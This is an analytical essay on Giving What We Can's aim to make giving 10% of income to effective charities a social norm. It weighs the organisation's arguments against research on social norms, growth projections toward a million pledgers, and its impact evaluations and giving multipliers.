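# Giving What We Can's strategy of making large, effective donations a social norm

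## What Giving What We Can wants to change, and why it thinks it can

Giving What We Can is a charity that asks people to give at least a tenth of their income to wherever it will do the most good per dollar. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched it in Oxford in November 2009 with Ord's wife Bernadette Young, then a physician in training. Ord had committed to giving away a large part of his own income that year, inspired by the ethicist Peter Singer, who argues that people in rich countries ought to help the distant poor. By its own count, Giving What We Can had 23 members at launch.

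Giving What We Can's main tool is the 10% Pledge, a public, lifelong and legally non-binding commitment to give at least 10% of income to highly effective charities. People who are not ready for that can take a Trial Pledge to give at least 1% of their income for a limited time. The organisation also runs a donation platform where anyone can give to the programmes it supports. It relies on specialist evaluators such as GiveWell to assess charities, and checks the evaluators' work. In November 2026 it reported 11,460 people with a 10% Pledge, 1,814 with an active Trial Pledge, and over $500 million in donations from its community since 2009.

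Giving What We Can grew unevenly. In 2011 it joined with 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, to form the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and acts on them. Volunteers did all of Giving What We Can's work until the summer of 2012, by its own account. After a closer merger in 2016, the Centre gave the pledge little staff time. Julia Wise, who led the work from 2017, already had a full-time role at the Centre, and Giving What We Can's *Our mistakes* lists a sign-up form that stayed broken for two weeks that year. The Centre counted 4,454 members at the end of 2019. The relaunch began in July 2020, when Giving What We Can (2020) introduced Luke Freeman as its new head. In August 2024 the organisation left its parent charity, by then called Effective Ventures, and became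 a separate legal entity because it wanted closer control of its governance, costs, and legal and reputational risks.

### What would count as a norm

Giving What We Can describes its mission as creating a cultural norm, under which people would give both "significantly" and "effectively". The organisation wrote in *Announcing our 2022 strategy and how you can help (and we're hiring!)* (2022) that it means this "quite literally", and that somewhat more money for effective charities would not achieve it.

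Philosophers who study social norms use the term more narrowly than most people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out an influential account by Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania. On this account, people follow a social norm because they prefer to conform, provided they believe that others in their group conform and that those others think people ought to. Bicchieri calls the first belief an empirical expectation and the second a normative expectation. Both are distinct from a person's private view of what is right, which often predicts behaviour poorly.

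Common or admirable behaviour isn't always a social norm. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, but nobody does it because the neighbours do. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, distinguishes moral norms, which people follow whatever others do, from social norms, which they follow only if others do too. Giving What We Can's 23 founding members seem to have been following a moral norm, since hardly anyone expected a stranger to give away a tenth of a salary. We can therefore learn little from their example about the much larger number of people who would give only if their friends and colleagues did.

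People's expectations about each other can also be wrong. In one study cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Even a widespread practice can fail to support a norm if people keep quiet about it. This is the reasoning behind the public part of the pledge, and Giving What We Can urges its members to talk about their donations so that others will make a habit of giving too.

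Suppose a billionaire gives $3 billion a year to the best charities available, the same sum that Giving What We Can hopes a million pledgers will one day give annually. The charities can do as much with the money in either case. But a schoolteacher who reads about the billionaire learns nothing about what other teachers give, and has no reason to think her colleagues expect her to give a tenth of her pay to such charities. Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2025 strategy* likewise distinguishes between making effective giving a norm and raising a lot of money quickly or from a small group.

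Giving What We Can has become more specific about which group it wants to adopt the norm. Its 2022 mission named no group. In 2025 it wrote that the 10% Pledge could become a norm among "at least the richest 1%", and probably among a much wider public. *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) describes a norm "among those who can afford it". Limiting the norm to that group makes the goal easier to reach, though it is still very distant.

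In the mission, "significantly" refers to how much people give and "effectively" to where they give it. A churchgoer who puts a tenth of her salary towards the parish roof gives significantly, and a man who sends $50 a year to a charity that hands out malaria nets gives effectively. A society could likewise make either kind of giving a norm without the other. Schubert and Caviola consider effectiveness more important in their book on the psychology of giving, *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind* (2024). They cite surveys in which experts estimated that the most effective charities do at least 100 times as much good per dollar as the average one, whereas persuading someone to double their donations is hard and only doubles the good.

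### The argument of 2022

Giving What We Can devotes only a few paragraphs of its 2022 strategy to why such a norm is within reach. It first argues that because Americans already donated $471 billion in 2020, changing where people give would be an enormous success even if nobody gave more.

Giving What We Can also argues that customs of giving differ greatly between cultures. Tithing, an established religious custom, means giving away 10% of one's income. Zakat, the Islamic duty of almsgiving, requires giving 2.5% of one's wealth. Myanmar's income per head is about $1,400 a year, but Giving What We Can calls it the world's second most charitable country, largely because its many Theravada Buddhists have a strong norm of regular giving. If the amount people give depends so much on their culture, then a culture in which most people give 10% is possible.

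Giving What We Can's third premise is that a better measure of charities might shape where people give, since a poor one already does. Many donors judge a charity by its overheads, the share of its budget spent on administration. The organisation regards this as a myth, and a somewhat arbitrary one, because a charity can have low overheads and achieve very little. Yet the idea has spread widely, and the rating services Charity Navigator and Charity Watch made overheads a central measure. The organisation could find no estimate of how much money the idea influences.

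Giving What We Can concludes from these premises that no strong, systematic reason prevents giving 10% effectively from becoming a cultural norm. It illustrates this hope with imagined scenes from the future: a family arguing over bed nets and cash transfers at Thanksgiving in 2030, an entrepreneur in 2050 who laughs at the thought of keeping her $10 billion, and a historian in 2070 who, like most people he knows, gives at least a tenth. By 2200, it imagines, people share their abundance so fairly that donating no longer makes much sense.

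The comparisons make a strong case that large, effective donations could become a social norm, but they are weaker evidence that an organisation with 16 core staff can bring this about.

### What holds religious giving up

Of the three religious customs, only the tithe matches the 10% Pledge in size. Zakat is a share of wealth rather than income, so a person with $100,000 in savings and a $50,000 salary would owe $2,500, or 5% of their income. The Myanmar example is about how regularly people give, and people can give every week without giving much. All three customs concern how much or how often people give, and none involves comparing charities by what they achieve, so the second premise supports only the "significantly" half of the mission.

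Religious customs also have supports that a pledge on a website lacks. Members of a congregation meet every week and can notice who gives. Doctrine sets the amount and provides a reason for it. Children watch their parents put money in the plate. *2025 Purpose of Giving*, a blog post by the fundraising consultancy Purpose Possible, describes religious institutions as the place where many American families taught their children to give, and notes that attendance is falling. On Bicchieri's account, these supports matter because praise, status, gossip and shame keep a social norm in force, and they depend on people knowing one another. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges*, more than 7,000 people from 95 countries had pledged 10% of their lifetime earnings by 2022. That is an average of about 75 per country, though they are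 not spread evenly. Some belong to local groups, but most still live and work among people who have not pledged.

However, research reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that people pick up new norms fairly easily when they marry or move from student to teacher, and that norms have formed quickly among complete strangers. Many norms begin in small, close-knit groups and then spread well beyond them. These findings do not support, as a general theory, the sociologist Talcott Parsons's view that people absorb norms through an upbringing that starts in infancy. If he were right, the absence of pledging families would be a serious handicap. So a secular norm of giving does not strictly need a church. But according to the same review, there is no simple way to change a social norm on purpose, as a legislature can change a law, and most norms arise without anyone planning them.

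National figures give some idea of how much giving habits change. Schubert and Caviola put American donations at about 2% of gross domestic product, using the total for 2022. The latest estimate, in Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026), is a record in current dollars and 3.0% above the previous year after inflation, but it is still about 2% of an economy of a little over $30 trillion.

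Total giving has held steady, but living individuals are giving a smaller share of their disposable income. They gave 1.7% in 2025, down from 2.4% in 2000 and 2005. Individuals supplied 64% of all donations in 2025, which Fortune (2026) reported as the second-lowest share ever, while bequests rose by almost a fifth that year. The figures for living individuals matter most here because the proposed norm concerns what people do with their income. A 10% norm would mean roughly a sixfold increase in the share they give.

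Even religious giving, the model for the pledge, is shrinking as a share of donations in the United States. Religion is still the largest category of recipient, at $151.58 billion or about a quarter of the total, but Giving USA estimates that the amount was flat in 2025 after inflation, while total giving grew. Purpose Possible had noted the same decline in religion's share a year earlier. This doesn't refute the claim that giving customs vary between cultures, but it suggests that within one rich country they shift slowly, and lately in the wrong direction.

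### Whether donors could come to expect effectiveness

The overhead example is meant to support the other half of the mission, but the analogy is weaker than it looks. Donors can apply the overhead test without giving up anything they care about. Someone whose mother died of cancer can compare the administrative costs of several cancer charities and pick the one with the lowest. If the same person chose by good done per dollar, they may have to leave cancer charities altogether and pay for malaria prevention in a country they have never visited.

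Experiments suggest that most donors would not put effectiveness ahead of personal preference. Schubert and Caviola describe a 2018 series of studies by Jonathan Berman and colleagues. In one, participants learned that independent evaluators rated arthritis research the most effective of three kinds of medical research, heart disease research second and cancer research last. Most people chose cancer research anyway, and only a small minority chose arthritis. In another, participants judged what a donor named Mary ought to do if one charity would achieve more but she felt more drawn to another. Most said she should follow her heart.

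This second result matters more for the mission because it bears on what people expect of each other. So does a third study, in which researchers asked about the president of a medical research centre and most participants wanted the money to go to arthritis research. People seem to hold a norm of effectiveness that they apply to officials who spend on behalf of others, but not to private donors.

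Donors' habits match these expectations. In a 2015 survey of American donors that Schubert and Caviola cite, only 38% had done any research before giving, and 9% had compared several charities. When Schubert, Caviola and a colleague asked 170 people to name a highly effective charity, five named one that expert researchers would also consider highly effective.

Schubert and Caviola find this somewhat encouraging. They think few people object to a donor who picks the most effective charity, and the main problem is that nobody rewards the choice. If so, Giving What We Can would have to establish a new norm but not overcome an opposing one. The answers about Mary fit this reading badly, because participants said what she *should* do, which is closer to an opposing norm than to the absence of one. Later in the book, Schubert and Caviola themselves write of "a norm against effective altruism".

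Argument alone seems unlikely to change that. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman ran a contest in which the five best of about 100 short moral arguments raised the average gift from $2.58 to between $3.32 and $3.98, out of a possible $10. But the contest measured only a single small donation, and it didn't test whether people would choose effective charities. Schubert and Caviola found in their own study that most people accepted the principle of saving more lives rather than fewer, but then ignored it in new donation choices where nobody mentioned it.

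Giving What We Can puts more hope in a chain reaction that would start with the minority who already find the ideas attractive. As their number grows, more people have at least one friend or colleague who gives this way, even if most of the people around them don't. Some of them start giving this way too, and influence others in turn. Attitudes have shifted this way before. American approval of interracial marriage rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021, and support for same-sex marriage rose from 40% in 2009 to two thirds in 2018.

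Schubert and Caviola acknowledge that these precedents have limits. Campaigners for equal marriage could point to an injustice in their own society, while the people and animals that effective donors try to help are far away or not yet born, and effectiveness is an abstract idea to campaign for. They conclude that it is hard to say which considerations weigh more. Another difference seems to me more important for this organisation. People give up almost nothing when they change their minds about other people's marriages, but a 10% Pledge costs them a tenth of their income every year. Bicchieri observes that people follow the norms they have learned by default until conforming demands too much of them. The chain reaction also has to start with a friend or colleague who already gives effectively, and by Schubert and Caviola's account most people have nobody like that among their family, friends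 or workmates.

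## Why the plans count pledgers as well as dollars

Giving can spread from friend to friend only if the people who give tell others about it, so Giving What We Can has built publicity into the pledge. Its website has a public list of members. In July 2024, when Giving What We Can (2024) gave the 10% Pledge its present name, it also asked pledgers to put a small orange diamond beside their names on social media. It hoped that people who kept seeing the diamonds would find out what they meant. It chose the new name because people could remember and repeat it. People had called the old one, the Giving What We Can Pledge, everything from "the income pledge" to "the giving all we can pledge", and some had confused it with the Giving Pledge for billionaires. Giving What We Can's *Pledge Pin* describes gold pins for members who are keeping their pledge, with black enamel after one year, white after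 ten and red after twenty.

*Social change happens one person at a time*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why this might work. People tend to copy what they see others do, which psychologists call social proof. They also judge what a good person does by what they believe most people around them do or think. So each person who gives publicly makes it a little easier for the next person.

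An accountant might add the diamond to her profile. A colleague asks about it and learns that she gives away a tenth of her salary and still takes holidays. Giving 10% now looks less odd to him, because someone with the same job and similar rent does it. If he joins, a third colleague sees two pledgers instead of one and runs less risk of looking like a crank. The essay predicts an S-shaped curve, in which growth is slow for years, then fast, then slow again when mostly sceptics are left, some of whom may never join.

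In Bicchieri's terms, the accountant has changed what her colleague expects other people to do, but not yet what he thinks they expect of him.

The essay cites a study from Saudi Arabia, where custom lets men decide whether their wives work outside the home. Most young men there had no objection, but they thought that most other young men did. After researchers told them the truth, many more women applied for jobs over the next four months. Giving What We Can cannot do quite the same, because the truth about giving is discouraging. Americans on average give far less than 10%, and few seem to expect private donors to put effectiveness first. Publicity can correct the belief that nobody gives 10%, but it can't show that most people do.

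According to Giving What We Can's *What we achieved together* (2025), referrals from friends and family were the organization's largest identifiable source of growth in 2024. That fits the theory, though a friend can also persuade someone by argument, with no norm involved.

### What experiments on social influence have found

The broadest evidence comes from *Social Norms and Charitable Giving* (2025), a meta-analysis that pooled 113 samples with 100,469 people in 22 countries. It found a correlation of 0.18 between social norms and giving, so norms account for about 3% of the variation in giving. The link was stronger for norms about what people ought to do than for those about what they actually do. It was also stronger when the norm came from friends and family, which favours conversations between friends over statistics on a website. But the link was weaker for norms that researchers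 presented to participants than for norms the participants already held, and an organisation trying to create a norm has to present it to people who don't yet hold it.

Even that modest figure may be too high. UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* describes a review of giving experiments that researchers had repeated. Messages such as "most people give X" had far weaker effects when retested, or none. According to the review, meta-analyses built only on published studies are likely to overstate effects.

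A high example can also make people less likely to donate while raising the amounts given. Sabato (2025), in *Thinking of norms—or being told what they are*, gave 376 participants either a high or a low figure for what people donate or ought to donate. The high figure made people less willing to donate at all, but those who did donate gave more. *The Effect of Social Information on Giving from Lapsed Donors* analyses a field experiment in which a large nonprofit wrote to people who had stopped giving. Letters that mentioned another donor's relatively large gift made people less likely to donate but raised the amounts given.

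Ten percent of income is a very high figure to show a typical donor. If these results carry over, the orange diamond would put some people off while encouraging a few to give a lot. That could raise more money, but a norm depends on many people joining in. The Trial Pledge at least gives those who are put off a smaller commitment to start with.

The closest test of the diamond is a study of HelpAttack!, an app through which people pledged money to charities on social media. Lacetera, Macis and Mele (2015), in *Viral Altruism*, first found that when users broadcast a pledge, their contacts made more pledges. This finding drew on nearly 3,500 pledges, according to UK Fundraising's *Social media drives response but can fail on donations, says study*. The researchers then ran an experiment that randomised whether initial pledges were broadcast. The results suggested that the contacts had pledged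 because they resembled their friends, not because they had seen the broadcast. The campaigns reached about 6.4 million users and attracted many clicks and likes, but only 30 donations.

A further survey experiment suggested that the app's fee and role as an intermediary had put donors off, so a campaign with a different design might work better. A pledger who wears the diamond for years among people she knows is also likely to make more of an impression than one post from an app. Still, the study is a reason for caution about the referrals from friends and family. People befriend others like themselves, and some of those friends might have pledged anyway.

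Other researchers have asked how many committed people it takes to overturn a convention. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes a 2018 experiment by Centola and colleagues, in which bots tried to get groups of people to adopt a new name for something. Only a very small minority of participants switched when bots made up less than 25% of a group, but uptake reached 72% when bots made up at least 25%.

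*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) puts the typical threshold for changing a convention at 20–30% and stresses that conventions change when people get reinforcement from several neighbours in their network. But *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) found in a mathematical model that a very small minority can be enough if people are slow to change their views, and that group size also affects the threshold.

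People can switch to a new name without giving anything up, and they gain by using the same name as everyone else. People who take the 10% Pledge give up a tenth of their income and gain much less from matching their neighbours. The share of people needed to make such giving normal could therefore be well above 25%. None of the experiments described here required a lifelong commitment or anything close to a tenth of a participant's income.

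### How the goal became a million pledgers

In 2022 Giving What We Can described its goal as cultural change and expected much of the benefit to be hard to measure. It hoped, for instance, that a significant proportion of politicians would take the pledge and that the rest would feel some pressure to do so. Several staff members reported they had influenced other people's giving in ways that would never appear in its figures.

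Giving What We Can's *Our strategy* (2023) kept the mission and measured progress by the number of "active effective givers", the about 13,000 people who had donated through its platform or reported a pledge donation in the past year. Pledges were one of three products, alongside advice on where to give and the donation platform. Everyone included had given something that year, but someone who gave $50 once, with no pledge, counted as much as someone who had given 10% for a decade.

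Giving What We Can made pledges its main focus in early 2024, more to raise donations than to change norms. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, traces the change to the previous evaluation, for 2020–2022, and attributes roughly 75% of the organisation's impact in 2023 and 2024 to its work on pledges. Whitfield measures impact as donations from pledgers and platform users and leaves out their influence on the people around them, so the evaluation supports pledges as a way to raise money but doesn't test whether they spread a norm.

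When Giving What We Can renamed the pledge that July, it was aiming for 10,000 active 10% pledgers by the end of 2024, then 100,000, and eventually a million. It passed 10,000 in 2025. In April of that year, it added a dollar figure to the largest target, so that the million pledgers would give $3 billion a year to high-impact charities. It included the headcount because a large sum from a small group would not make effective giving a norm.

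The dollar target also makes up for a weakness in the headcount target. Giving What We Can counts anyone who has taken any of its pledges, so a million people could meet the headcount target with Trial Pledges alone. If each gave 1% of a $50,000 salary, they would give $500 million a year, a sixth of the dollar target. Even together, the two targets don't guarantee that giving is widely shared, since 2,000 pledgers giving $1 million a year each would supply two thirds of the money.

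Giving What We Can made cuts alongside the target because, according to *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025), it had spread limited resources over too many projects. It gave up a Canadian branch that was close to getting charitable status, a funding partnership in Australia and the translated pages of its website. It also ended a lottery in which donors pooled their money and the winner decided where all of it went. The cuts left it focused on the United States and the United Kingdom, its largest markets.

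Two of the cuts are harder to reconcile with the mission. The first was the charity election programme, in which high school students research three charities and vote on which receives up to $2,000. The programme expected to reach about 15,000 votes in seven countries by the summer of 2025. Giving What We Can called it valuable but only tangentially related to growing the pledge, and helped it look for a new sponsor. The organisation also ended its support for local groups in several major cities, each of which had received $250 a year, partly because they "haven't been a major driver of growth". It encouraged them to carry on under another name. Schools and local groups are places where people learn what others expect of them, as congregations are for tithing, so a student who votes in a charity election may well help to establish a norm without adding to the number of pledgers.

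In 2026 Giving What We Can kept its focus on the two countries and on people who can afford to pledge, while still welcoming anyone who wants to give. The main change was that it made the donation platform more central. The platform makes pledges easier to keep, and donors' voluntary tips help fund the organisation. But people can also use it without pledging. By the end of 2028 Giving What We Can wants the platform to support more than $100 million a year in grants, which would put it among the 200 largest private funders in the world.

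The new target for grants brings the amount of money moved back towards the centre of the strategy. One rich donor giving $10 million would raise grants by as much as 2,000 pledgers giving $5,000 each. The long-term goal is still a million pledgers, but the organisation could meet the new target without changing any norm.

### Whether a million pledgers by 2040 is realistic

Giving What We Can signed up 1,080 new 10% pledgers in 2025 and wants about 1,500 in 2026, roughly 40% more. It writes that this puts it on track to reach a million pledgers and $3 billion a year by 2040. Max, its Chief Growth Officer, has explained that the 40% refers to new pledges each year, not total pledgers.

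We calculated the projections below ourselves. They start from a little over 10,000 people who had taken the 10% pledge by the end of 2025 and optimistically assume that nobody ever gives up the pledge.

| Yearly growth in new 10% Pledges | 10% pledgers at the end of 2040 | Year the total passes a million |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | about 145,000 | 2050 |
| 40% | about 595,000 | 2042 |
| 46% | about 1,000,000 | 2040 |

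The lowest rate, 40%, is the one that Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* gives for 2025. At that rate, the organisation would have about 600,000 people with 10% Pledges by 2040. Its target of a million covers all types of pledge, and 10% Pledges make up a little over 80% of the current total. If they made up 80% in 2040, there would be about 745,000 pledgers of all kinds. To reach a million, other pledges would have to grow to about two fifths of the total. This is possible, since the number of new Trial Pledges grew by 43% in 2025, but many of the million would then have promised far less than a tenth of their income.

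Fifteen years of 40% growth would also be a sharp break with the past. Whitfield puts new 10% Pledges at around 1,200 a year in 2020–2022, roughly 600 in 2023 and roughly 900 in 2024. The 1,080 in 2025 continued the recovery but were still below the 2020–2022 average. According to Max, the number planned for 2026 would about match the largest growth so far. To keep growing by 40% a year, Giving What We Can would need about 168,000 new 10% Pledges in 2040 alone.

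Giving What We Can's donation target looks easier to reach than its pledger target. In 2025 it had almost 10,000 10% pledgers, who gave nearly $50 million a year to high-impact charities, or roughly $5,000 each. Meeting both targets would take about 100 times as many pledgers but only 60 times as much money, or $3,000 per pledger. We calculate that donations would have to grow by about 30% a year to reach $3 billion in 2040.

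An average of $3,000 is 10% of a $30,000 income, well below what the richest 1% of the world earn. The target therefore allows for smaller pledges and for people who stop giving. A lower average is also plausible because CEARCH, an outside research group that evaluated Giving What We Can, found that earlier pledgers give more than later ones.

Giving What We Can seems to have pushed back one nearer milestone by a year. In April 2025 it aimed to double its pledge community by the end of 2027, which would have meant roughly 20,000 people. Ten months later it said it was working towards 20,000 or more pledgers by the end of 2028. The later date fits its growth plans better. If the number of new pledges rose 40% each year, it would have about 14,000 people with 10% pledges at the end of 2027 and about 17,000 a year later, plus some people with other pledges.

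### Where the pledgers would have to be

Giving What We Can notes that 1% of the world's richest 1%, about 800,000 people, could meet its target, so the goal doesn't require an implausible share of those who can afford to give. But in 2025 the organisation hoped to establish a norm among the richest 1%, and about 99% of them would still not have pledged. A quarter of the richest 1%, the tipping point in the naming experiment, would be about 20 million people.

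A million pledgers spread evenly over the world would be about one person in 8,000. Even if they all lived in the United States and the United Kingdom, they would be about one in 400. Most people there would have no close friend who had pledged, and most of the rest would have only one. The research on conventions suggests that people change when several of their contacts already have.

The same million people could make up a quarter of a population of four million. Even the 11,460 people who had a 10% Pledge in November 2026 would be a quarter of a town or profession of about 46,000. In a firm with 200 employees, 50 pledgers would be enough. The threshold for something as costly as the pledge could be quite different from a quarter, but a small community would still need far fewer pledgers than a country to reach it.

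Concentrating pledgers in a few groups also has risks. A norm among the doctors of one city might not spread beyond them, and pledgers who mostly know each other have fewer outsiders to persuade. Scattered pledgers still give money, and any of them might start a new cluster. But many norms begin in small, close-knit groups.

Fifty pledgers add the same number to the total whether they work at one firm or live in fifty different countries, but they are likely to change what their colleagues consider normal only if they work together. Giving What We Can's strategies for 2025 and 2026 prioritise two countries and an income group, but no profession or city. Its newest methods could either concentrate pledgers or scatter them. Max says the organisation's first long-form video, from 2026, is for effective altruists to share with friends outside the movement, which could lead several people in one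 social circle to pledge. But most of its views have come through YouTube's algorithm, which can just as easily show it to people who don't know any pledgers.

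## How much giving does the organisation cause?

Suppose a doctor who already gives $8,000 a year to a malaria charity takes the 10% Pledge and goes on giving the same amount to the same charity. Giving What We Can now records an extra $8,000 a year, but the charity receives no more than before. The pledge has added nothing to counterfactual giving, which means donations that people would not have made, or would have sent to less effective charities, without Giving What We Can.

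The Center for Global Development illustrates the same idea with two nonprofits. One wins a $2 million government contract over three qualified rivals, and the other persuades a rich person to donate $1 million instead of spending it on luxuries. The contract is worth twice as much, but only the donation clearly adds to the money available for good causes.

Credit is harder to assign when a donor would have given nothing if either Giving What We Can or the evaluator GiveWell had been absent. Whitfield credits Giving What We Can with the whole donation, so that it has a reason to work with such donors. If GiveWell did the same, adding the two organisations' totals would count those donations twice.

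### From money moved to a multiplier

Giving What We Can sums up its impact in a giving multiplier, the dollars of counterfactual giving to highly effective charities per dollar it spends. In Giving What We Can's *Our impact*, the organisation accepts that below 1x its funders could do more good by giving to those charities directly. The formula is:

giving multiplier = (value from pledges + value from other donations − opportunity cost of staff labour) ÷ spending

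With Whitfield's best guesses for 2023 and 2024, in millions of dollars, that is (20.4 + 7.0 − 3.9) ÷ 3.9, or about 6x.

The value from pledges is the average of two estimates. The first is the $19.3 million that existing pledgers gave in those two years because of Giving What We Can. The second is the $21.6 million that people who pledged in those years will give over their lifetimes because of it. Adding the two would count the same donations twice, once when someone pledges and again when they donate. Other donations are gifts that people without a pledge make through the platform.

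The labour cost allows for the good that staff might have done elsewhere. Whitfield assumes they could have earned twice as much and given half away. The labour cost therefore equals spending and lowers the multiplier by exactly 1.

Pledgers give much more than Giving What We Can causes them to give. They recorded $66.7 million in donations over the two years, excluding the four who average more than $1 million a year. Whitfield credits Giving What We Can with about 29% of that amount.

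### What one 10% Pledge is worth

Pledgers who record their donations give about $8,500 a year on average. Someone who gave that much every year from age 30 to 65 would donate almost $300,000 in total. The average across everyone who takes the 10% Pledge is far lower because many stop recording donations, and some never start.

| Step in the 2023–2024 estimate | Value per 10% Pledge |
|---|---|
| Donations recorded before retirement | $88,199 |
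| Add 14% for donations that pledgers don't record | $100,600 |
| Discount future donations by 3.5% a year | $60,960 |
| Keep the 77% that goes to highly effective charities | $47,192 |
| Keep the 33% that Giving What We Can causes | $15,446 |

The discount for time is there because a charity can use or invest money sooner if it arrives sooner. Whitfield counts a charity as effective mainly if Giving What We Can supports it or another impact-focused evaluator recommends it. The test is pass or fail, so a dollar to the best charity counts the same as a dollar to one that barely qualifies. With conservative assumptions throughout, the value of a pledge falls to $5,824.

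The last step is the hardest to check, because nobody can observe what a pledger would have done without Giving What We Can. Whitfield's team relied on two surveys of pledgers. In one, 244 people gave usable answers when asked what fraction of their pledge donations they would still have made if they had never encountered the organisation. They chose from ranges, which the team converted to numbers. If someone chose "roughly half as much", for example, the team attributed half of that person's giving to Giving What We Can. In the other survey, 130 people estimated a dollar amount for 2023. After the team weighted the answers by donation size, respondents in both surveys credited the organisation with about 55% of their giving.

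But more than half of the people who received the first survey, and more than four fifths of those who received the second, didn't answer the question. People who think Giving What We Can had little influence on their giving, or who have stopped giving, may be less likely to reply. Whitfield therefore assumes that the organisation influenced non-respondents half as much as respondents, which lowers the two results to 40.2% and 37.6%. A weighted average of these results and older survey evidence gives 37.3% for general pledgers.

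The team surveyed major pledgers separately, contacting 29 and hearing from 19. It excluded two who gave more than $1 million a year and reported no influence. After the same adjustment for non-respondents, the remaining answers produced an estimate of 13.7%. General pledgers supply about 81% of pledge donations and major pledgers about 19%, so the overall estimate is 0.81 × 37.3% + 0.19 × 13.7%, or 32.7%.

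Whitfield admits having no strong reason for choosing a half. If Giving What We Can influenced non-respondents only a quarter as much as respondents, the overall figure would be 26%. The answers may also be wrong, since the surveys ask people to imagine never having come across an organisation they have joined. The difference between large and small donors is more believable, because it appeared in several surveys. Among general pledgers, the largest donors credited Giving What We Can with about 40% of their giving and smaller ones with 55% to 70%. Giving What We Can seems to have the most influence on people with ordinary incomes, who would have to be most of the donors if large donations became a norm.

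### Why the multiplier fell from 30x to 6x

In its first evaluation, for 2020–2022, Giving What We Can estimated a multiplier of 30x, or 9x on conservative assumptions. Two real changes explain most of the fall to 6x in 2023–2024. Spending rose from about $760,000 a year to $2 million, partly because of the one-off cost of leaving Effective Ventures, and about 40% fewer people a year took the 10% Pledge. Whitfield calculates that the multiplier would have been about 17x if spending had stayed the same.

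The rest came from changes in method, which suggest that the 30x was too high to begin with. Whitfield lowered the estimated value of a 10% Pledge by about 35% and left out platform donors without a pledge who gave $140,000 or more in a year. The team surveyed nine such donors. Five replied, and only one said Giving What We Can had increased their giving, by about $4,000.

If every conservative assumption held at once, the 2023–2024 multiplier would be 0.9x, and funders would have done slightly better to give to the charities directly. Whitfield considers that very unlikely. The result depends heavily on the assumption that staff could earn four times as much elsewhere and give half of it away. Using the best-guess labour cost instead, and keeping every other conservative assumption, would raise the multiplier to about 1.9x.

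Giving What We Can reported that in 2025 it caused $16 million in giving and cost its funders $2.3 million, a multiplier of 7x. It attributes the rise from 6x to growth, including a 35% increase in the pledge donations it caused to go to high-impact charities. The growth is encouraging, but the rise in the multiplier is small compared with the uncertainty in either number.

### What an extra dollar would do

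These multipliers are averages, calculated by dividing all the giving an organisation caused by all its spending. Someone deciding whether to fund it needs the marginal multiplier, which is the giving that an extra dollar would cause. For example, an organisation that spends $2 million and causes $12 million in giving has an average multiplier of 6x. If another $100,000 would cause only $200,000 more, its marginal multiplier is 2x. The marginal multiplier is usually lower because organisations tend to do their most productive work first.

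The main outside estimate comes from CEARCH, the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research. By January 2025, it had estimated that each extra dollar spent on promoting pledges in 2025 would raise about $13 for GiveWell's top charities, after correcting an error in its original figure of $14. This marginal return is about twice the average that Giving What We Can later reported for 2023–2024.

The two estimates treat pledgers' giving differently. CEARCH found that the total given by each year's new pledgers stayed about the same over time, and it added an allowance for unreported donations. Using newer data, Whitfield found that average recorded donations fall over time, and saw no clear sign that most non-reporters were donating. CEARCH used Giving What We Can's own records and surveys alongside outside comparisons, so its estimate is only partly independent. Joel Tan, who answered questions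 for CEARCH, said that using the most pessimistic value for every important input would give an estimate of 0x, and using the most optimistic would give 100x.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum inferred from CEARCH's working that the marginal multiplier was about 18% of the average, which would reduce the 6x for 2023–2024 to roughly 1x. The evaluation's author replied that the marginal multiplier should be closer to the average. The average includes fixed costs such as running the donation platform, while most new money goes into finding ways to win pledges. Giving What We Can takes on such new work only if it expects a multiplier of at least 5x, which it may not achieve.

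Better evidence may come from 2026, when the organisation is spending more. In the comments on *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)*, one reader pointed out that if the multiplier for 2026 falls well below 7x, the extra spending must have achieved much less than 7x. Others expected the effects of the spending to be delayed, since someone who first hears of the pledge in 2026 might not take it until years later.

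### Whether pledgers keep the pledge

According to Whitfield, 59% of people who take the 10% Pledge record a donation in their first year and about 30% do so five years later. Whitfield assumes that the share then settles at 28% until retirement, although the data cover only about ten years. The estimate of $88,199 in recorded lifetime donations depends heavily on this assumption, because more than nine tenths of it comes from people who keep recording at that long-term rate.

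A forum commenter, Jeff, had questioned such a plateau when Giving What We Can published its 2020–2022 evaluation. The organisation then believed that average giving rose with the age of a pledge, because those who stayed gave more. Jeff plotted the records and found that the share of people reporting was still falling, by an average of 2% a year from the fifth year on and perhaps faster among recent pledgers. If the 28% shrank by 2% a year after year five, recorded lifetime donations in Whitfield's model would be about a fifth lower, or nearly two fifths lower at 5% a year.

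The 2025 evaluation partly supports Jeff. Giving What We Can found that 10% pledgers drop out faster than it had thought, but that those who stay give more over time, so it still values a pledge at about $15,000. The larger gifts roughly make up for the dropouts in money raised, but not in building a norm, which depends on many people giving. The Trial Pledge looks better for the norm, because trial pledgers who go on to take the 10% Pledge are much more likely than average to keep it. The organisation has also more than doubled its estimate of a Trial Pledge's value, to $5,000.

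Someone who stops recording donations may still be giving, since the pledge doesn't require anyone to report. In 2023, about 5,300 of the roughly 8,100 people with a 10% pledge recorded nothing. When Whitfield's team surveyed 475 of them, only about a tenth replied, but 28 said the records were wrong, and the 23 who gave a figure had donated an average of $4,760 each. The team then followed up with people who hadn't replied, and answers from a very small sample suggested that many of them were not giving to effective charities.

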